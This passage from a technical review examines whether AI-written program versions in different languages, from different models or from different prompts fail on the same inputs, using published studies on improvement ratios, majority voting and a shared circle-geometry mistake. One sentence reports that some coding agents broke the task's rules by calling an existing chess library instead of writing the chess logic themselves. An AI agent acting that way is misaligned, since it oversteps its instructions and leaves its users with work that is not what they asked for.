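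Take a made-up pool of 1,000 C++ programs, of which 995 are perfect and five share a bug that makes them fail on 50 of the 5,000 tests. The average failure probability is 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005. Pair it with a Java pool that also has 995 perfect programs and five that fail on 50 tests. The ratio depends on how many of those tests are the same:

| Tests that both bugs affect | Improvement ratio |
|---|---|
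| All 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 10,000 |
| None | Infinite |

In the first row, changing the language moves no failures, but the ratio is still 200 because a faulty C++ program will almost always be paired with a perfect Java program. In the last row, the ratio is infinite because two bugs happen not to overlap, and one more faulty program could bring it down to a few thousand. Van der Meulen and Revilla suspected that a similar effect was behind the enormous gains from Pascal in their Factovisors data.

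The published counts suggest that this matters for the AI pools. For Factors and Factorials, 383 AI-written C programs passed all 99 tests. In a pool of that size, an average failure probability of 0.0001 amounts to about four failed tests. The ratio of 1,362 for C with Java therefore depends on roughly one coincident failure, without which it would have been infinite.

More evidence supports the 44,378, but not as much as its size suggests. For 3n+1, 3,848 C++ programs and 3,636 Java programs were perfect. If all of them stayed in the pools, there were at least 14 million possible pairs and 70 billion combinations of a pair and a test. A failure probability of 1.1 in a billion corresponds to about 80 coincident failures among those combinations, compared with about 175 under independence. One C++ program and one Java program that failed together on 100 tests would make up the difference.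 The combinations are also not separate pieces of evidence, since the same few faulty programs appear in thousands of pairs.

The filtering also limits which mistakes are left to study. Programs with the most common mistake fail whenever i is larger than j, which is 74.5% of the 3n+1 tests. Even one such program among all 5,272 usable C++ programs would raise the average failure probability to about 0.00014, nearly three times the level in the table, so the pools that produced the figure of 44,378 can't contain any. The figure describes how languages differ after thorough testing has removed that misreading, which is useful to someone who has good tests. It isn't evidence that using different languages protects against a misreading that nobody thought to test for.

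Almeida and colleagues warn that in the most reliable pools, where few faulty programs remain, one type of fault often dominates and can artificially inflate the gain.

The tests also limit the results. No 3n+1 sequence starting from a number up to 100 rises above 9,232, so overflow of a 32-bit number can't explain any difference between the languages on this task. Factovisors allows zero and numbers up to about two billion, but its tests used the same small ranges as 3n+1, so they could not reveal a coincident failure at m = 0 or one that occurs only when m is very large.

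### Temperature and human partners

The ratios are far smaller when weak programs are kept. When Almeida and colleagues paired all usable AI-written programs generated at the same temperature, the ratio peaked at 3.51 for 3n+1 and 4.73 for Factovisors, both at the highest temperature, 1.5. For Factors and Factorials it stayed near 1.15, so a second version prevented only about one failure in eight. Higher temperatures also produced fewer usable programs. Factovisors had 3,723 at temperature 0.5 but 1,964 at 1.5.

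Temperature made no difference when the partner was a human program. The ratio for 3n+1 was about 2.34 at every setting. One divided by 2.34 is 0.43, which is also the share of human programs that failed when i was larger than j. This suggests that the AI-written programs failed mostly on those inputs at every temperature, and that the human partner also failed on them 43% of the time.

Among more reliable programs, pairs of one human and one AI-written version usually did better than pairs from either source alone:

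| Task and failure probability of a single version | Human with human | AI with AI | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 0.0001 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| Factovisors, 0.00001 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

Drawing both versions at random from one combined pool worked less well. On 3n+1 it gave a ratio of 561, because many pairs consisted of two human programs. Getting the full benefit requires one version from each source. The human programs also date from before language models were in common use, and a program written today with an AI assistant may pair less well with an AI-written version.

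The type of model mattered too. On Factovisors, at a failure probability of 0.00001, pairing a human program with a commercial model's version improved reliability by a factor of 1,251, compared with 167 for an open-weight model's version. On 3n+1 at the same level, pairing human programs with open-weight models' programs gave a factor of over 2.9 million, 29 times what independence would give. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive and attribute the reliability of those pairs almost entirely to the human program. In some pools, human and AI-written programs failed together less often than independent versions would, but the same few leftover faults could produce that result.

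### The price of an unfamiliar language

Pascal was the most promising partner for C and C++ in the human data, but models wrote it badly. Of the 6,200 Pascal programs for 3n+1, 65.7% were unusable, compared with 15.5% in the other three languages. Almeida and colleagues think the likely reason is that models saw few Pascal examples in training. Even the commercial models lost more than half of their Pascal programs on two of the tasks:

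| Language | 3n+1: unusable | 3n+1: usable programs that passed every test | Factovisors: unusable | Factovisors: usable programs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6% | 97.7% | 2.8% | 69.6% |
| C++ | 0.1% | 99.7% | 14.5% | 85.2% |
| Java | 0.6% | 93.0% | 5.6% | 71.5% |
| Pascal | 50.5% | 87.9% | 60.5% | 86.0% |

The usable Pascal programs were often good. On Factovisors, they passed every test slightly more often than the C++ programs did, which may be because only the stronger models could write usable Pascal. An unusable program is the least harmful kind of failure, because it never reaches the vote and the user can ask for another. At the commercial models' rate for Factovisors, getting one usable Pascal program takes about two and a half requests.

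But Almeida and colleagues had too few highly reliable Pascal programs to compare Pascal with the other languages at the lowest failure probabilities. Pascal had helped pairs of human-written programs when the programs were fairly reliable, so the main question about Pascal remains unanswered.

A common language doesn't necessarily give good results. In the 224-problem study, Nogueira and colleagues found that 45.0% of the Java programs were fully correct, compared with 36.2% in Rust and 34.8% in C. Rust's strict compiler rejected 23,416 programs in the error collection of Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, more than three times as many as Java's. Some of those rejections probably kept real mistakes out of the finished versions, while others concerned rules that exist only in Rust.

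Coding agents can compile and correct their own programs, so unfamiliar languages are more practical to use. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, write chess programs in 17 languages, including COBOL, an old business language, and Brainfuck, a joke language with eight commands. The agents produced at least one working program in every language. A first version in a mainstream language typically took a handful of prompts and cost about $2 to $30. In the harder languages, it took 25 to 50 prompts and cost about $60 to $480. The strongest chess programs were all written in mainstream compiled languages.

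Acher and Jézéquel also compared the code and found that the agents followed the same overall plan in every language, but adapted it to the language's usual style and chose different features within it. This suggests that a new language alone doesn't make a model find a new algorithm, although the researchers didn't measure whether the programs made the same mistakes. A few programs broke the rules by calling an existing chess library instead of implementing chess themselves. Versions in different languages that use the same library will share its faults, so an instruction to change the language should also restrict which libraries the versions may use.

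## Do coding agents repeat the same mistake in every language?

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues tested whether coding agents' programs in different languages fail on the same inputs. They gave the agents Knight and Leveson's missile-launch problem and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. About a third of the versions that passed the initial tests later failed on exactly the same inputs, and this group included programs in all three languages.

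### Sixty-nine programs for one specification

The study used five agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Most ran with several language models, which gave 23 combinations of agent and model. Each combination wrote one program in each language, for a total of 69. As in the original experiment, a program had to pass 200 tests to count as a version.

Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed. Twelve didn't produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. The Shape of Code points out that the agents got no chance to repair these programs, so the pass rate may understate what they can do when they see which tests failed. The pass rate varied more between agents than between languages. Cursor passed on all 6 of its attempts and Gemini CLI on 8 of 15, while the rates for Python and Pascal were 78% and 57%.

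Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 versions on the same million random inputs. Of the 21 versions that failed at least once, 18 failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs, two failed on fewer than 100, and one failed on 10,469.

### How many shared failures would chance produce?

To work out how many coincident failures to expect under independence, Ron and colleagues used Knight and Leveson's test. If version i fails on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and failures are independent, then on any one input:

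P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₄₈)

P(exactly one fails) = P(no version fails) × the sum of pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no version fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Multiplying the last probability by a million gives 115, the expected number of inputs with a coincident failure if failures were independent. The actual number was 429. The standard deviation under independence is about 11, so the actual number was 29 standard deviations above the expected number. The threshold for rejecting independence was 2.6 standard deviations.

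Repeating the calculation within each language gives a more revealing result:

| Language | Versions | Expected inputs with a coincident failure | Actual inputs with a coincident failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |
| All together | 48 | 115 | 429 |

The actual number is 155 times the expected one for Pascal but only 3.7 times for all the versions together. This difference comes mostly from the way the test counts, rather than from mixing languages. An input counts once whether two versions fail on it or sixteen do. Adding more versions with the same mistake therefore leaves the actual number at 419, while the expected number rises with every extra pair. About 85 of the expected 115 also come from pairs that include the one version with 10,469 failures. Without that version, the expected number would be about 30 and the actual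 number would still be at least 419.

The same count, 419, appears in three separate groups, which suggests that one mistake occurs in all three languages. Comparing the versions pair by pair confirms that the inputs are the same too.

### Comparing failure vectors

The correlation phi measures how closely two failure vectors match. Suppose two versions run on N tests, the first fails F₁ of them, the second fails F₂, and both fail B. Then

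φ = (N × B − F₁ × F₂) / √(F₁ × (N − F₁) × F₂ × (N − F₂))

If two versions each fail on 419 of a million inputs, φ is 1 when all 419 inputs are the same, 0.48 when 200 are, and −0.0004 when none are. With failures this rare, φ can't fall far below zero, so a slightly negative value only means that the two versions never failed together.

φ can also be low when two versions' failures overlap seriously. Suppose one version fails on 10,469 inputs, including all 419 on which another version fails. Their φ is only 0.2, yet the first version offers no protection against any of the second's failures.

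Ron and colleagues report φ for pairs in different languages and for pairs written by the same or different agents. They give no figures for pairs in the same language, but subtracting the cross-language pairs from the totals supplies them:

| Pairs of versions | All pairs | Pairs in which both versions failed at least once | Pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
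| Different languages | 761 | 146 | 81 |
| Same language | 367 | 64 | 40 |
| Different agents | 907 | 158 | 87 |
| Same agent | 221 | 52 | 34 |

Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 55% of those in different languages matched perfectly, compared with 63% of those in the same language. The difference nearly disappears when pairs with a failure-free version are included, with perfect matches in 10.6% of pairs in different languages and 10.9% in the same language. Using a different agent made slightly more difference, with perfect matches in 9.6% of pairs from different agents and 15.4% from the same agent.

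Almost all the perfect matches come from a single group of versions, so these pairs are not separate pieces of evidence. If A fails on exactly the same inputs as B, and B on the same inputs as C, then A and C match too. The 21 versions that failed can only form 121 perfect pairs if 16 of them all match each other, which gives 120 pairs, and two of the others form one more pair. Given the published counts for each combination of languages, the group of 16 must contain eight Rust, four Python and four Pascal versions.

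A perfect match on a million inputs doesn't prove two mistakes are identical. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reran four of the programs on new random inputs. Two of them, one in Rust and one in Pascal, had failed equally often on the original inputs, but on five new sets their failure counts differed by up to two, for example 374 and 372. The mistakes probably differ in some detail, but such a small difference would hardly help a vote.

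The rerun used a slightly different collection of programs, with 421 failures instead of the published 419. Some of the failing programs were written by Codex, although Ron and colleagues report that none of the Codex versions failed. Their comparison of agents is therefore less certain than their comparison of languages.

### The wrong circle

Ron and colleagues read the faulty programs and found that most failures came from two of the task's 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

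Take the points A = (0, 0), B = (8, 0) and C = (4, 2), which form a wide, flat triangle:

1. A and B are 8 apart, so no circle with a radius below 4 can contain both.
2. The circle with centre (4, 0) and radius 4 passes through A and B. C is only 2 from its centre and so lies inside. The smallest circle therefore has a radius of 4.
3. A circle through all three points must be the same distance from each. Its centre is (4, −3), and its radius is 5.

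The faulty versions use 5 where the answer is 4. Whether this matters depends on the radius in the input:

| Radius allowed | Do the points fit? | Answer from a faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | No |
| 4.5 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Yes | Yes |

The two circles differ only if the triangle is obtuse, with one angle greater than 90 degrees. Here the angle at C is about 127 degrees. If C were at (4, 6), all the angles would be below 90 degrees, and both methods would give a radius of about 4.33.

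A Pascal version written by Claude Code came close to the right method. It first checked that no two points were farther apart than the diameter of the allowed circle, which is the only check needed when the points form an obtuse triangle. With an allowed radius of 4.5, the points pass because the largest distance between them is 8 and the diameter is 9. But the program then calculated the circle through all three points and rejected them.

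People have made the same mistake on this task. *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994), a report from the program verification company ORA, describes student code from Syracuse University that always used the circle through the three points. The models may have learned the error from human programs like these, but Ron and colleagues didn't trace its source.

Nothing about Python, Rust or Pascal makes this mistake less likely. A compiler can reject a number of the wrong type, but it accepts a radius of either 4 or 5. A model that uses the circle through three points can write the same formula in any language. Telling the model to use a different method for the geometry might have more effect, but Ron and colleagues varied only the agent, the model and the language.

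### Why did the mistake survive testing?

The mistake caused only 419 failures in a million tests, even though obtuse triangles are common. Condition 9 is met when *at least one* set of three points, taken at fixed intervals in the list, doesn't fit in the circle. If any set really doesn't fit, a faulty version still gives the correct answer, "yes". The mistake changes the result only when every set fits and the program wrongly rejects one of them.

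Condition 14 requires one set of three points that does not fit in a first circle and one set that fits in a second circle. A faulty version can get either part wrong, by treating a set that fits in the first circle as one that doesn't, or by missing the only set that fits in the second.

The initial screen of 200 random tests gave little protection, because a version that fails on 419 inputs per million has a 92% chance of passing all 200. A single test with an obtuse triangle and a radius between those of the two circles would reveal the mistake, but only if someone thought to write it.

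How often a mistake causes failures also depends on how the tester chooses the inputs. Ron and colleagues drew the coordinates evenly from −100 to 100. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) instead made some coordinates more likely than others, which brought the points closer together on average. The failure rate rose by a factor of up to 3.9 for three of the four programs tested and fell for the fourth, which was in Python. The figure of 419 therefore applies to one choice of inputs, and a real radar would supply different ones.

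### An angle with two correct answers

Some of the other failures come from rounding. Conditions 3 and 10 ask whether the angle formed by three points is clearly different from a straight line. With angles in radians, where a half turn is π, the condition is met if

angle < π − ε or angle > π + ε

where ε is a number supplied with the input. Three points define two angles, one on each side, which add up to 2π. The specification allows either. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, because if one angle is below π − ε, the other is above π + ε.

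But the task also requires programs to compare numbers using only their six most significant digits. Suppose ε is 3 and the smaller angle is 0.141591:

| Angle used | Value | Limit | Comparison at six digits | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.141591 | π − 3 = 0.141593 | 0.141591 is below 0.141593 | Yes |
| Larger | 6.141594 | π + 3 = 6.141593 | 6.14159 equals 6.14159 | No |

One of the larger number's six digits comes before the decimal point, so the small difference disappears. The reference program used the smaller angle. Versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used the larger angle and were counted as wrong on such inputs, although the specification allows it.

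ORA had criticised the original experiment for a similar reason. It argued that two sound programs can disagree on borderline inputs because they round differently, so disagreeing with the reference program doesn't prove that a version is faulty. It suggested running the reference program several times with tiny random changes to the numbers it compares, and accepting any answer that one of those runs produces. It also recommended that studies of N-version programming use a task without numerical calculations.

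This objection applies to the angle failures but not to the main result, because a radius of 5 instead of 4 is far too large an error to be a rounding difference.

The distinction also affects how to prevent the failures. Ron and colleagues conclude that the shared faults come from a small set of weaknesses in the specification. That is right for the angles, where the specification should say which one to compare. But the wording about circles is clear. Each version had to check whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, and the faulty ones used the wrong geometry. A hint about obtuse triangles would probably have helped, but whoever wrote it would already have to know about the mistake.

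The remaining faults were more varied. One was a wrong formula for the radius of a circle. Another was measuring the distance to the segment between two points when the task required the distance to the whole line through them. Some versions also omitted a necessary check on whether there were enough points for a condition to apply. These faults occurred only in the Python and Pascal versions. All the failures in Rust came from conditions 9 and 14.

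### What did voting gain?

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single versions to 68% of groups. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single version failed on 10,469.

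The paper presents this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting clearly helps here, but the averages make the gain look larger than it would be for most users, because the version with 10,469 failures accounts for 56% of all single-version failures. Without it, a single version averages about 173 failures.

Removing that version would lower the average for groups of three much less. Any group with at least two of the 16 matching versions fails on all 419 inputs where those versions fail. Such groups make up 26% of the possible groups among the other 47 versions, and these failures alone bring the average to 111. Voting would therefore reduce failures by a factor of at most 1.6, instead of the published 3. Most of the published gain comes from outvoting one bad program, which is useful only if better testing wouldn't have removed it first.

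The students' versions gained much more from voting:

| Failures per million inputs | Students' versions | Agents' versions |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 387 |
| Majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Majority of three if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

On average, a single agent's version failed less often than a single student's version, but groups of three agents' versions failed more often than groups of three students' versions. The two experiments used different test inputs and reference programs, so the absolute numbers aren't strictly comparable, but grouping reduced failures by a factor of about 19 for the students and only 3 for the agents. At most eight of the 27 students' versions ever failed together, so no mistake among them was as widespread as the circle mistake.

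Choosing one version in each language barely reduces the chance of including matching versions. Of the 3,978 groups with one Python, one Rust and one Pascal version, 25.3% contain at least two of the 16 matching versions, compared with 25.4% of all groups of three.

This result comes from one task with one dominant mistake. Changing the language could make more of a difference on a task where the common mistakes concern memory or the size of numbers. Ron and colleagues also had only one program from each combination of agent, model and language. The group of 16 includes nearly half of the Rust versions but less than a quarter of the Python ones, and with so few programs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

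## Which helps more: another prompt, another language or another model?

A study of one task, with one program from each combination of agent, model and language, can't show which difference between versions matters most. In July 2026, Nogueira and colleagues compared the three approaches on 224 problems, using 12 models, five languages and three prompt styles. Mixing models improved majority voting the most, mixing languages improved it less, and mixing prompts hardly helped. Even with different models, voting achieved less than half the gain expected if the versions had failed independently.

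The problems came from a collection of 1,651 programming-contest tasks. The researchers dropped 824 as too hard for models, 342 as too easy, 255 whose human solutions averaged fewer than 50 lines, and six that allowed more than one right answer. They used these prompts:

- **Plain:** asks directly for a program.
- **Chain of thought:** asks the model to reason step by step before writing the program.
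- **Out of the box:** asks for an unconventional or creative solution.

For every problem, each model wrote five programs in each combination of language (C, C++, Java, Python or Rust) and prompt. That makes 900 programs per problem and 201,600 in all. The models ranged from the small Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers left out the largest models, partly because of the cost.

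Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases on average, such as the largest input the task allows. Three basic tests served as a screen, and 40.8% of the programs failed it. Another 40.2% passed every test. The remaining 19.0% passed the screen but failed at least one other test, and these programs provide the evidence about shared failures. Stricter and looser screens led to the same main conclusions.

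### Counting shared failures

Suppose one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂. If the failures fall at random, the expected number of shared failures is F₁ × F₂ / T. The overlap score measures how far the actual number is from this, in standard deviations:

Z = (shared failures − F₁F₂/T) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)))

If one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, the expected number of shared failures is 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Z is 2.4 if they share three failures and −0.3 if they share only one.

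On ordinary tests, the average score was 2.04, and in an average problem 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. On edge cases, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of such pairs to 71.8%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that programs fail together more often on difficult inputs.

The rise from 2.04 to 3.39 exaggerates the difference between ordinary tests and edge cases, because Z also grows with the number of tests. Z equals φ, the correlation that Ron and colleagues used for failure vectors, multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. Two programs with identical failures therefore score 3 on ten tests but about 4.4 on 20 or 21. The average φ is roughly 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.77 for edge cases. If the three screening tests were among the ten ordinary ones, only seven remained for the comparison. The ordinary average would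 then be 0.83, and edge cases would no longer look worse.

### How much of the possible gain does a vote achieve?

The overlap score doesn't show how much a shared failure costs. For that, Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes and calculated their redundancy effectiveness:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

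Reliability here is the probability of passing every test for a problem, so one wrong answer means failing the whole problem. An effectiveness of 1 means voting improved reliability as much as it would have if failures had been independent, and 0 means it brought no improvement.

Suppose program A passes all ten tests and programs B and C each fail one. The average reliability of the three is 1/3, because only A is fully correct. In the formula, B and C each fail any given test independently with probability 0.1. They both fail a given test with probability 0.01, so the vote passes all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. The possible gain is 0.904 − 0.333 = 0.571.

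- **B and C fail different tests:** the vote is fully correct. It gains 0.667, so the effectiveness is 1.17.
- **B and C fail the same test:** the vote is wrong on that test. It loses 0.333, so the effectiveness is −0.58.

A single group can therefore score above 1 or below 0. The published figures are the total gain over many groups divided by the total possible gain. In this example, an overall effectiveness of 0.44 would mean that B and C fail the same test about 42% of the time, compared with 10% if their failures were independent.

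Across all the programs, reliability rose from 0.88 for a single version to 0.90 for a majority of three and 0.91 for a majority of five. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five. If the versions had failed independently, reliability would have been roughly 0.93 with three and 0.95 with five.

These figures probably cover only the ordinary tests. Since 19.0% of all the programs passed the screen and then failed another test, the average reliability of a single version on the full set of tests can't be above 0.81. The gain from voting may well be different on edge cases.

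### Prompts, languages and models compared

The table shows how effective groups are when all their members have the same prompt, language or model, and when they mix at least two.

| What the versions share or mix | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
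| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

In groups of three versions, each of the 12 models did better when grouped with other models than when grouped only with its own programs. The difference between same and mixed groups was statistically significant for models (p < 0.001) and languages (p = 0.007), and barely so for prompts (p = 0.043).

The mixed columns show 0.44 everywhere because they cover nearly the same groups. A group of three programs counts as mixing models if its programs come from at least two models, whatever their languages and prompts. If the programs were split evenly across models, languages and prompts, about 99% of random groups of three would mix models, 96% would mix languages and 89% would mix prompts.

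The columns for "same" are more informative. Three programs from one model usually differ in language or prompt, but voting among them achieves only 0.27 of the possible gain. Three programs written from one prompt usually come from different models and languages, and voting among them achieves 0.41. The table therefore shows how much a vote loses when all three programs share one feature, but not how much a second language adds when the model and the prompt stay fixed.

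Some pairs of models worked much better than others. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average overlap score of only 0.80 and reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had an overlap score of 2.40. Voting among five programs from Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was worse than using one of them. For pairs of languages, effectiveness with three versions varied only from 0.41 to 0.45, so the choice of pair made little difference.

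Higher effectiveness doesn't necessarily mean a more reliable system. Groups of three from a single model had an average reliability of 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 for mixed groups. Strong models raise the single-model average because they have more programs that pass the screen and so contribute more groups. A model with twice as many usable programs can form about eight times as many groups of three. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97 under voting, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone.

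### Different failures from one cause

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the 224 problems. They mostly chose problems where failures overlapped unusually much or little, so the sample isn't typical of the full set.

In one problem, programs must determine whether values on a grid are connected, which depends on their positions. The 34 partly correct programs had 16 different failure patterns, but most of the programs made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. Half of the 34 programs came from just two models.

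A simplified version shows how one flaw can produce different failures. Suppose a program must decide whether the filled cells of a 3 × 3 grid form one group, where cells touch only along their sides. Two faulty programs just count the filled cells, and each has its own threshold:

| Filled cells | Right answer | Program with a threshold of 3 | Program with a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top row | Connected | Connected | Not connected (wrong) |
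| A diagonal | Not connected | Connected (wrong) | Not connected |
| The four corners and the centre | Not connected | Connected (wrong) | Connected (wrong) |

The top row and the diagonal both have three filled cells, so a program that only counts filled cells can't get both right. Changing the threshold changes which cases fail but doesn't fix the flaw.

The researchers describe such variety as an illusion of diversity. That seems too strong for these inputs, because a vote among the two programs and a correct third one would give the right answer for the top row and the diagonal, and fail only on the last grid. But programs with the same flaw may fail together much more often on other inputs, so a low overlap in failures on a few tests isn't a good reason to trust them.

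In another problem, many programs repeated a step K times instead of calculating the answer directly, so they ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. A different algorithm would remove the fault, while another language would at most make the loop somewhat faster.

### Why did language matter so much in one study?

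The benefit Almeida and colleagues found from combining C++ and Java looks very large next to the other results, but the three studies differ in almost every respect that could affect its size.

| | Almeida and colleagues | Nogueira and colleagues | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3 short number problems | 224 problems of medium difficulty | 1 problem with 15 mostly geometric conditions |
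| Authors | 14 models | 12 models | 23 combinations of agent and model |
| Programs kept | The most reliable ones, down to a chosen failure rate | Those that passed 3 basic tests | Those that passed 200 random tests |
| System | One-out-of-two | Majority of three or five | Majority of three |
| Main result for language | Improvement ratio of 44,378 for C++ with Java, against 4,790 for random pairs | Effectiveness of 0.44 for mixed languages, against 0.37 for one language | Nearly as many identical failures across languages as within one |

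Much of the contrast comes from the different scales. The random pairs achieve 0.9998 of the gain available under independence, and the C++ and Java pairs achieve 1.00003, so the ninefold difference in the improvement ratio is a difference of about 0.0002 in effectiveness. Conversely, raising reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 reduces failures from 0.12 to 0.10, an improvement ratio of only 1.2.

Even random pairs do so well because filtering leaves almost only perfect programs in those pools. By contrast, about one in three of the programs that passed Nogueira and colleagues' screen failed at least one other test. A one-out-of-two system also needs only one correct program, while a majority vote needs most of its programs to be correct.

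Van der Meulen and Revilla also found that using different languages helped only among fairly reliable programs, so the programs in the 224-problem study may have been too unreliable to show a benefit.

That can't explain the agents' programs, which were far more reliable but still had the same circle error in all three languages. So switching languages seems to help when other common mistakes are already gone and the remaining ones depend on the language.

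### Why did asking for variety work in one study and not in another?

Jangra and Muresan found that repeatedly asking one model for a different algorithm produced more varied programs than combining 24 models. Nogueira and colleagues found that prompts hardly mattered and models mattered most. These results are compatible because the researchers used very different prompts and measured different programs.

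The DivAlgo prompt shows the model its earlier programs and defines what counts as different: another way of reducing the problem to a simpler one, a data structure that changes the running time, or another argument for why the program is correct. The out-of-the-box prompt asks for something unconventional without showing the model what it has already written, so five separate requests can produce the same program five times.

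This prompt seems to have changed the programs little. C++ programs from the same model had an average CodeBLEU similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models. Using the same prompt instead of a different one raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. The prompt also reduced correctness slightly, with 37.8% of its programs passing every test, against 40.0% for the plain prompt.

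Mixed groups also didn't always include a program from a prompt that asked for variety. With equal numbers of programs from each prompt, a quarter of the mixed groups of three would contain only plain and chain-of-thought versions. The small gain from mixing prompts is evidence that a vague request does little, but not that showing a model its earlier programs or naming an algorithm would fail.

The two studies also looked at different parts of the models' output. Jangra and Muresan counted only correct programs, while the overlap score uses only programs that failed at least one test. A model could produce five correct algorithms and still make the same mistake at zero whenever it gets one of them wrong. Two models could also mostly use the same algorithm but make different mistakes in it, so mixing them might reduce the failures they share without adding any algorithms.

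### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether AI-written versions fail together less often when each is assigned a different, named algorithm.

Each existing study lacks part of the evidence needed for this comparison. Narula and colleagues named the algorithm in 120 requests, but every program passed its tests, so there were no failures to compare. Jangra and Muresan named approaches but discarded the programs that failed. Ron and colleagues did not suggest algorithms in their prompts. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that differences in model, language and temperature are only indirect proxies for differences in logic and algorithm.

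Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*. They gave three models 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling and packing, with 4,577 inputs in total. In one condition, the model had to write its own search algorithm in Python. In another, it wrote a Python program stating the variables and rules, and an existing solver, OR-Tools, did the searching. The method changed while the model and the language stayed the same.

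The researchers then checked whether wrong answers from a model's own search came from problems that it also got wrong with the solver. Their estimates are approximate:

| Model | Wrong answers from its own search | Share from problems it also got wrong with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 739 | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 377 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 262 | 71% |

One problem requires fitting small squares into a large one. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a search that gave up on large inputs and placed every small square in the same corner, which is never a valid answer. It didn't make this mistake with the solver, because it no longer had to write the search. In a kidney-exchange problem, all three models mishandled a special value in the specification whichever method they used. Both results match the expectation that a new method can remove a mistake in the procedure but not a misreading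 of the task.

The figures still don't show how often two such versions would fail together. Wang and colleagues matched failures by problem, but two programs can fail the same problem on different inputs. They also didn't compare the overlap with what would be expected if the failures were independent. OR-Tools is mature software, so some of the improvement comes from replacing a weak search with a good one, which would help even without a second version.

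Their results also show that pushing a model towards another method can make its programs worse. When a prompt asked for an efficient search, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an exhaustive check from its program for one number puzzle and relied on a biased random search. The share of correct answers fell from 82.6% to 8.7%.

A direct test could work like this:

1. Choose about 50 components that have at least two well-known algorithms and that the model sometimes gets wrong.
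2. Write four prompts for each component that differ in only one sentence. One names algorithm A, one names algorithm B, one names A in different words, and one names no algorithm.
3. Ask one model for 200 programs per prompt in a single language, each in a separate session.
4. Put all the programs through the same basic screen and keep those that later fail.
5. Identify the algorithm that each program actually uses.
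6. Run all the programs on the same ordinary and extreme inputs, and compare their answers with an oracle.
7. Calculate how often two A versions, two B versions, and one of each fail together.
8. Repeat this with a second language and a second model, changing one at a time.

The reworded prompt would show how much of any effect comes from wording alone. Step 8 would compare algorithms, languages and models on the same scale, which no existing study does.

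The mixed pair's failure rate should be compared with that of the better same-algorithm pair, not just with the average of the two, because Salako's proof shows that the mixed pair can't be worse than that average in a one-out-of-two system. Uncertainty estimates should reflect the number of components and programs, not the number of pairs.

Only about 69 out of 200 programs would follow the instruction at the 34.7% rate that Jangra and Muresan found for approaches a model didn't normally choose. The researchers should therefore report results for all the programs that received an instruction, since that is what a developer would get from the prompt alone. They should also report separate results for the programs that followed it, which would be closer to the effect of the algorithm itself.

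The instructions must also not correct a known mistake. Telling every agent to find the smallest circle containing three points, for example, would improve the specification, which would help a single version just as much. So someone who hasn't seen the models' mistakes should choose the algorithms.

With one model and one language, the experiment needs 40,000 programs, about a fifth of the number that Nogueira and colleagues requested.

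## Can models rewrite existing code into versions with different faults?

Experiments on AI-written versions usually start from a specification. A team that already has a working program could instead give it to a model and ask for a different version. This is convenient when no full specification exists, because the program shows what the new version must do. But the model may also copy the program's mistakes.

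One Factovisors program counts one factor of 2 in the number 4 instead of two. A model rewriting this program is supposed to preserve its behaviour, including the mistake, whereas a model working from the task statement has no particular reason to make it. The table lists the mistakes that each method is likely to carry over. "Interface" here means the inputs that code accepts and the outputs it returns.

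| Method | Mistakes the new version is likely to share | Mistakes it may avoid |
|---|---|---|
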